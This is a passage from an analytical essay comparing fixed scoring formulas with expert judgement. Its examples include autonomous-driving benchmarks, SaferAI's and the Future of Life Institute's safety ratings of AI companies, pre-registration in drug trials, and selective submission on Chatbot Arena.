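Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, split the work more explicitly. Their model looks at a scene and decides which of seven checks make sense there, such as lane keeping, progress or time to collision. Ordinary code then measures the path on each check, and the score is

score = (g₁w₁s₁ + g₂w₂s₂ + …) / (g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + …)

where s is a sub-score, w its fixed weight, and g the model's view of whether the check is relevant, from 0 to 1. In the example of the stopped van, setting g to 0 for lane keeping would raise the human driver's score from 0.86 to 0.98 under EPDMS's weights.

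To train and test DriveJudge, the researchers showed people clips in which a human driver had scored badly on some rule and asked whether the driving was reasonable. The test set had 1,083 clips, 23.3 per cent of them unreasonable. EPDMS scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one 57.67 per cent of the time, compared with 78.90 per cent for DriveJudge and 50 per cent expected by chance.

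The most useful comparison is between two versions of the smaller DriveJudge model. The version that scored each clip directly reached 68.67 per cent, while the version that chose the checks and left the measuring and adding to code reached 77.95 per cent. Both had extra training, so the first probably did worse because such models are poor at judging distances. This supports Dawes's division of labour, although the judge here is software that learned from people.

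In the method's published formula, a collision is one term in the average, so it lowers the score without setting it to zero. The model could also drop the collision check, despite instructions that collisions always matter. A designer could prevent both problems by keeping the safety gates fixed and letting the model choose only among the other checks.

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs and reported 82.83 per cent agreement, compared with 76.33 for DriveCritic and 56.50 for EPDMS. They first removed pairs they considered ambiguous, which left 862. A measure that always selects the path closer to the human driver's matched the label in 608 of these pairs (70.53 per cent), but would have matched 912 in the full set. The 304 removed pairs must therefore all have been ones where the annotator preferred the human path, and the full set contains exactly 304 progress-only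 pairs with that label.

If those are the pairs that were removed, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining pair that differs only in progress. DriveJudge would have struggled with the removed pairs, because turning checks on and off can't rank the slower of two otherwise perfect paths higher when the same checks apply to both. The 82.83 per cent is then weak evidence that the system recognises when a driver should hold back, and failing to recognise this was the clearest weakness of EPDMS.

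The most telling result for ranking is that DriveJudge and EPDMS put eight planners in almost the same order. Sun and colleagues scored the planners on NAVSIM's test scenes with both methods, and only third and fourth place swapped. Those two planners were 0.006 apart under EPDMS and 0.001 apart under DriveJudge. DriveJudge scored every planner between 0.057 and 0.069 higher than EPDMS did. Judging the context of each scene can matter a great deal in a hard case but make almost no difference to an average over thousands of scenes. It is more likely to matter when a company studies individual failures or uses the score to train a planner.

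### Turning ratings into a score

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, from its 2025 challenge for end-to-end planners, uses experts at an earlier stage. Song and colleagues say that experts provide three reference paths for each scene and give them different scores. A new planner's path then gets a score based on the closest reference path.

The experts can consider anything they see in the scene, and their ratings then stay the same for every planner. Unlike a comparison with one recorded drive, the method also allows for more than one good way to handle a situation. A planner might score well for waiting behind an obstacle or for going around it, if the experts approved of both.

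But no expert looks at the planner's own path. A path that ends up near a highly rated one could still pass too close to a cyclist whom the reference path avoided. The ratings are also expensive to collect, and Song and colleagues complain that without a public marking guide nobody knows what separates a 7 from an 8. Publishing a guide would take little work. Combining the score with a separate collision check would address the more serious problem of unsafe paths that score well.

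### SaferAI's formula and the institute's panel

Safety ratings of AI companies allow a rare comparison between a formula and a panel using similar evidence. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks by a fixed scheme. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on evidence SaferAI collected, but the institute's own reviewers decide the grades.

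*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method, which has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A definite promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers gave 12 companies a total of 780 scores and published a reason for each one.

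This is close to what Dawes proposed. People still make hundreds of judgements, but each concerns a narrow question, and a formula combines them. For example, an earlier version of the scheme, in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), gave Anthropic 25 per cent for describing in words how much risk it would accept, and 0 on two criteria that required numbers. The three criteria have equal weights, so their average is about 8 per cent. This average makes up 80 per cent of the mark for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20 per cent is for how the company chose its tolerance, where Anthropic also got 0, so its mark for setting a risk tolerance was 7 per cent.

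Five companies appear in both SaferAI's paper and the institute's July 2026 index.

| Company | SaferAI's overall score | Panel's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings match except for Meta and Google DeepMind. The panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so this agreement supports either method less than agreement between independent rankings would. SaferAI and the panel also rated different versions of some documents. SaferAI's paper covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025. The panel's evidence runs to June 2026, by which time Anthropic had replaced that policy and Google DeepMind had extended its own.

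Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework commits more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring systems after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on optional wording. Under the earlier version's weights, the criterion for describing a risk tolerance in words counts for about 2.3 per cent of the total. Raising one company's score on it from 25 to 75 per cent would add about 1.2 points, enough to reverse the order. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about such scores.

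Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is just as narrow and depends on the weights. Anthropic scored 49 per cent for governance and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI did better on identifying and analysing risks. If the weight on governance fell from 25 per cent of the total to below about 19, with the other three groups still weighted equally, OpenAI would come first.

SaferAI's scheme also misses relevant facts because it takes documents at face value. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's testing. The scheme can give xAI marks for the promise but deducts none for breaking it. It also doesn't account for whether a company set its danger thresholds so high that they would never apply. The institute's reviewers could consider such facts. In the July 2026 index they criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening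 their promises to pause development.

A scheme that scores published documents also can't rate a company that hasn't published any. Z.ai and Mistral promised safety frameworks at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but didn't publish them, so SaferAI's paper leaves both companies out. The panel gave them a D- and an F. Readers comparing companies would probably want to know that a promised framework was never published, and the panel's grades reflect this better than an omission does.

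But the panel's freedom makes its grades harder to explain. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all lack a published framework, and the Future of Life Institute says all three ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while DeepSeek got an F. The reviewers may have had good reasons for the difference, or one of them may just have graded more harshly. With SaferAI's scheme, a reader could find the criterion that separated two companies and argue about it.

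The two methods could be combined without much extra work. The institute's reviewers could score each of SaferAI's criteria, use fixed weights to turn those scores into a provisional grade, and record any fact that the criteria miss. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI company violates its own framework, so after some years of enforcement, researchers may be able to check whether SaferAI's scores or the panel's grades better predicted which companies would break their commitments.

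## Does fixing the rule in advance prevent convenient choices?

Anyone who runs that check on SaferAI's scores and the panel's grades will first have to define what counts as a broken commitment. If they do so after learning which companies have paid fines, they can pick a definition that favours the method they prefer. Defining it beforehand prevents this, and supporters of fixed formulas want the same protection for rankings.

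### Choices left open until the results arrive

Someone who may choose the weights after seeing the results can pick any system that is strictly best on one metric and make it the winner. Suppose all sub-scores run from 0 to 1, and a system leads every rival by at least d on one metric. With weight w on that metric, the lead is worth at least w·d. On all the other metrics together, the system can lose at most 1 − w. It therefore comes first whenever

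w·d > 1 − w, which is the same as w > 1 / (1 + d).

Planner C leads on progress by 0.13, so giving progress a weight above about 0.885 guarantees C first place, however badly it does on the other metrics. Most readers would object to such a lopsided weight, but one that high is needed only in the worst case. In the earlier reweighting, each of the three planners came first under some set of ordinary-looking weights, including B, which isn't best on any metric.

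If one system beats another on every metric, changing the weights can't reverse their order, but changing the scenes can. A planner with a worse average on every metric may still be better on motorways, and a ranking based only on motorway scenes would put it first. The choice of metrics and normalisation can also change the order.

Teams can also choose which runs to report. If TransFuser's scores on NAVSIM are normally distributed, with the standard deviation of 0.56 mentioned earlier, the best of ten training runs would on average score about 0.86 higher than a typical run. That is more than the gap between the best and worst of the four planners in the benchmark's main comparison.

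A researcher with three reasonable options each for the metrics, scenes, normalisation, weights and runs can rank the same systems in 243 ways, and readers may see only one. Even an honest researcher who tries a few versions and keeps the one that looks most sensible may not notice that it looks sensible because the expected system won.

### What drug trials fix in advance

Drug regulators have rules against convenient choices. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is the American edition of guidance that regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States wrote together. It tells companies to name a primary variable, the main outcome of the trial, in a plan written before the trial begins. There should generally be only one, and it should be defined exactly. "Mortality" is too vague, because researchers could compare either the share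 of patients alive on a certain date or the whole pattern of survival times.

In most such trials, neither the patients nor the staff know who is getting the drug. Once researchers break this blinding, redefining the primary variable "will almost always be unacceptable". Companies should also set pass marks before they see the results, which could easily bias their choice. The same applies to the collision limit, because limits of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 each made a different planner the winner.

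When no single measurement is enough, medical researchers may combine several into a composite variable, using a method they defined in advance. A composite variable is the closest equivalent in medicine to a ranking score.

The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) shows how being able to choose among outcomes raises the risk of a false claim of success. Under the usual test, a drug with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial on one outcome. If a company can claim success on any of several independent outcomes, that chance rises to about 5 per cent with two, 7 per cent with three and 22 per cent with ten. The increase can be smaller if the outcomes are correlated.

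Rankings often include no statistical test, which makes the problem worse. If two planners are equally good and a company can choose among ten independent ways of scoring them, its own planner will come out ahead on at least one 99.9 per cent of the time. Real scoring methods overlap a lot, so the true figure would be lower, but a single method already gives the company a 50 per cent chance.

Drug companies may still analyse their data in ways they hadn't planned. But under the 1998 guidance, only the planned analyses can count as confirming that a drug works. Unplanned analyses can help explain or support those findings and suggest ideas for later research. A benchmark could make the same distinction by publishing one official ranking under the recorded rule and labelling any other rankings exploratory.

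### When researchers switch outcomes

A recorded plan does little good if nobody compares it with what the researchers publish. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

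| What the project checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters that journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The project counted a changed outcome as correct if the authors declared it, because there are often good reasons for a change. Authors declared only about 14 per cent of their new outcomes.

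These figures don't show that authors switched outcomes to get better results, but Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that offers some evidence on this. Eight studies in the review looked at whether switching affected statistical significance, and they found that it favoured significant results in half the trials.

The journals did little to enforce the standard. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it left the main results unchanged. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, and only 29 of the trials had a public protocol written before the trial began.

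Driving benchmarks have an advantage here because the same code scores every entry, and no team can quietly replace a metric in an official contest. But a team writing its own paper can still choose which benchmarks and versions to report.

### How a fixed composite can hide the worst outcome

A rule fixed in advance can still give a misleading result. In an invented trial, 1,000 patients take a heart drug and 1,000 don't. Each patient has at most one of three events, and the composite outcome counts any of the three.

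| Event | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 24 |
| Heart attack | 40 | 41 |
| Hospital admission for chest pain | 140 | 95 |
| Any of the three | 200 | 160 |

The composite fell by a fifth, which is statistically significant. But the whole improvement came from hospital admissions, the least serious of the three events. The composite counts every event equally, and admissions are so common that they determine the total. Deaths rose slightly, perhaps by chance, so the trial gives no reason to think that the drug saves lives.

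The FDA's summary of its guidance notes that a single test on a composite avoids the problem of multiple chances, but advises researchers to look carefully at the choice of components and the effect on each. The 1998 guidance has a similar warning about ratings of a drug's overall usefulness, because two drugs can get the same rating even if one has little benefit and few side effects and the other has more of both. The FDA advises against using such a rating as the primary variable, and advises companies that do so anyway to consider adding specific benefits and harms as primary variables.

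PDMS is open to the same problem, because its gates lower only the score of the scene in which a failure happens. Suppose one planner never collides and covers 80 per cent of the reference distance in every scene, while another covers 90 per cent but hits cars in some scenes. If both are otherwise perfect, the second planner scores higher as long as it hits cars in fewer than about 43 scenes out of 1,000.

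Fixing the rule early can also move a convenient choice to an earlier stage, because whoever proposes weights for next year's contest has seen this year's results. A company whose planner drives very smoothly can argue for more weight on comfort. If it succeeds, the weights will favor its planner even though they were set before any new results arrived.

This is less harmful than choosing afterwards, because the company can't take advantage of lucky results it hasn't seen, and its rivals have time to object or make their own planners smoother. Organisers can help by publishing a draft of the rule for comment and requiring everyone who proposes a change to say which entries they have a stake in.

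### Publishing only the best of many entries

Companies can also gain an advantage without changing the rule. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses a statistical method called Bradley-Terry to turn these votes into a score for each model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. The leaderboard measures what users prefer rather than safety, but its scoring method was public and the same for everyone.

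Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. A model's score depends partly on luck in the votes, so the highest of several scores is on average too high.

To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

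In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, says that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise.

The copies differed only by chance, which supports the criticism, because a company exploits chance when it picks its best score. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are 95 per cent margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

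The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues give about 100 points from ten versions in a summary of their findings, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena puts it at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale, a model with an 11-point lead would win about 52 per cent of votes against the lower-scoring model, and one with a 100-point lead would win 64 per cent.

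Part of the gap arises because the two sides simulated different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, describes a simulation with identical submissions, so only luck can separate their scores. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differ in quality, as real ones usually do. A company that picks the best of these gets a model that users prefer, and this part of its advantage won't disappear as more votes come in.

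A ranking that compares the best of 27 versions from one company with the only version from another partly measures how many versions each company could test. LMArena thinks it is good for a benchmark to help developers find their best model, which is reasonable for a company choosing what to release. Private tests also give companies more user questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased their own entries from one to three, the share of questions they could collect rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

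LMArena is right that new votes reduce the part of a score due to luck, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. It plans to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer tested more than ten versions at once, so a developer that tests exactly ten avoids the label. If a labelled model already had 2,000 votes from private testing and these still count, about half the lucky advantage would remain when the label comes off. Counting only votes cast after the developer has chosen which version to release would remove the advantage completely.

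Singh and colleagues want every score, including those of private versions, to become permanently public. They also suggest limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Driving contests could likewise publish every scored entry, or they could score one final entry per team on scenes that nobody has used before.

### What to do when the rule is faulty

A rule fixed in advance may turn out to be wrong. CARLA's organisers, for example, learned that their formula rewarded planners for stopping early. Keeping such a rule makes the rankings misleading, but changing it means new scores can't be compared with older ones. By then the organisers also know which teams would gain from each possible change. There are at least four ways to reduce these problems.

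| Remedy | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions of the rule | Readers know which rule produced a score | They can't compare scores from different versions |
| Old and new scores side by side | Readers see who gains from the change | Teams tuned their older entries to the old rule |
| Amendments before new results | Organisers can't fit the change to new entries | They still know how earlier entries did |
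| A stated list of grounds for override | Organisers can act on a serious fault at once | Someone has to decide whether a case is on the list |

Drug trials rely mainly on amendments made before researchers learn who got the drug. Until then, researchers may look at their data and revise the plan. For example, they can recruit more patients if results vary more than expected. They should record when they finalised the analysis plan and when they learned who got the drug, so that others can check the order.

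Benchmark organisers could copy this by looking at pooled sub-scores from all entries, without team names or totals. If almost every planner passed the comfort check, for example, they could make it stricter without knowing who would benefit. This works best with many entries, because organisers may recognise a familiar team's results in a small contest.

Organisers who have kept the planned paths can easily produce scores under both the old and new formulas, since they only need to run the new one on those paths. The choice of version hardly matters to most readers if only planners with nearly equal scores change places, but readers will want a good explanation if the organisers' own planner moves from fifth to first. In either case, the new rule is fixed in advance only for entries that arrive after its publication.

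Combining remedies seems better than relying on any one. Organisers can number each version of the formula, amend it between contests, and publish scores under both the old and new versions for one contest after each change. But if the planner about to win has been driving in the oncoming lane, they can't wait until the next contest and need a way to overrule the formula.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

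A list of grounds for override might include a simulator fault, proof of cheating, or a serious danger that no metric captures. The last is a form of the broken-leg exception, and people tend to see such exceptions too often.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how well managers use this freedom. Fifteen firms introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers hire against its recommendations. The firms' 131 locations adopted the test at different times, according to an early abstract by Li, Hoffman and Kahn. In an early version of the paper, they report that workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer.

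Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who more often overruled the test hired worse workers. They should have hired better ones if they had overruled it because they knew something useful about the applicants. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

The study compares averages, so some overrides may have been right. Its findings also don't carry over fully to safety decisions, because firms learn within months or years how long a new hire stays, and a manager who hires for simple jobs sees many similar applicants. A safety board may have better reasons to overrule a formula, but it should have to show that its overrides help.

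The firms' data made this test possible because they linked recommendations, hiring decisions and later results. A safety board that wants to measure the value of its overrides would need to record:

- the result under the rule, before anyone changed it;
- the new decision, its date, who made it and which listed ground they relied on;
- the evidence they had at the time;
- a prediction that later events could prove wrong, such as that planner B will have fewer injury crashes per million miles than planner A;
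- any overrides that someone proposed but the board rejected;
- how both systems performed afterwards.

The last item is the hardest to get because if a board picks B over A, A may never drive on public roads, and nobody learns whether it would have done better. When both planners meet the safety minimum, a company could run each in a small fleet. Otherwise, it can at least keep testing the rejected planner in simulation.

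A single board may also make too few overrides to learn from. If its overrides were right 60 per cent of the time, it would need about 200 of them to have a good chance of detecting that they were better than a coin toss. A board that makes three a year would need to pool its records with those of other companies.

Until such evidence exists, companies could let a board stop a release that passed every limit, but not approve one that failed any of them. This would sometimes delay a safe system, but it would prevent the override that a company has the strongest incentive to make.

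### Fixing the steps of a judgement in advance

Expert panels can also commit themselves in advance without adopting a formula. Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony describe one way, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They designed it for business decisions such as whether to buy another company.

The decision makers first choose a handful of qualities that matter. They then rate each one independently, using only the evidence about that quality. They discuss the overall decision only after completing all the ratings, unless they discover something that rules out the deal, such as accounting fraud.

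When a board is considering a takeover, the team investigating the target ends each chapter of its report by rating how strongly the evidence in that chapter supports the deal, regardless of how much the topic matters. Board members consider each rating on their own, then discuss it together. They wait until they can see all the ratings side by side before they debate the deal as a whole and vote.

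The purpose is to stop an early impression from affecting all later judgements. People form such impressions quickly, change them slowly, and read unclear evidence in a way that fits them. For example, an investor impressed by a product may rate the managers too highly. Where similar decisions recur, the protocol also includes rating each case relative to earlier ones, because people can interpret a word like "strong" differently.

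The idea goes back to Kahneman's work in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits an overall rating, which predicted their success poorly. He had them score six traits separately, and a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better. Interviewers' intuitive ratings also became useful when they made them after scoring the traits, and combining these ratings with the average gave the best prediction. This is a reason to keep some overall judgement, as long as it is made after the separate scores.

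The evidence for the protocol itself is weaker. A venture capital firm that adopted it told the three researchers that it saved time and had led to better decisions in several cases. But the researchers admit that measuring the effects will take years. Most of their evidence comes from job interviews, where employers can later see how well people perform.

The AI Safety Index already has some of these features, including fixed domains and separate grades. But a reviewer who grades several domains may let a good impression of a company in one domain affect its grade in another. The institute could reduce this by having reviewers grade all nine companies on one domain before starting the next. Removing company names would also help, though reviewers would probably recognise many of the policies. Waymo's board could likewise rate crash risk, danger to pedestrians and badly placed stops separately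 before anyone recommends a release.

The protocol deliberately has no explicit weights. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say that executives reject weights as too mechanical, and that weights don't allow for interactions between criteria. They do advise treating some qualities as make-or-break and assessing those first, much as supporters of safety limits recommend.

This leaves one convenient choice open. A panel with separate ratings for planners A, B and C could still decide that progress matters most after noticing that its favourite, C, makes the most progress. To limit this, the panel could record a provisional ranking in advance, such as the one equal weights would give. Members could still use their judgement to override it, but they would have to give a reason each time, and someone could later check whether the overrides had improved the results.
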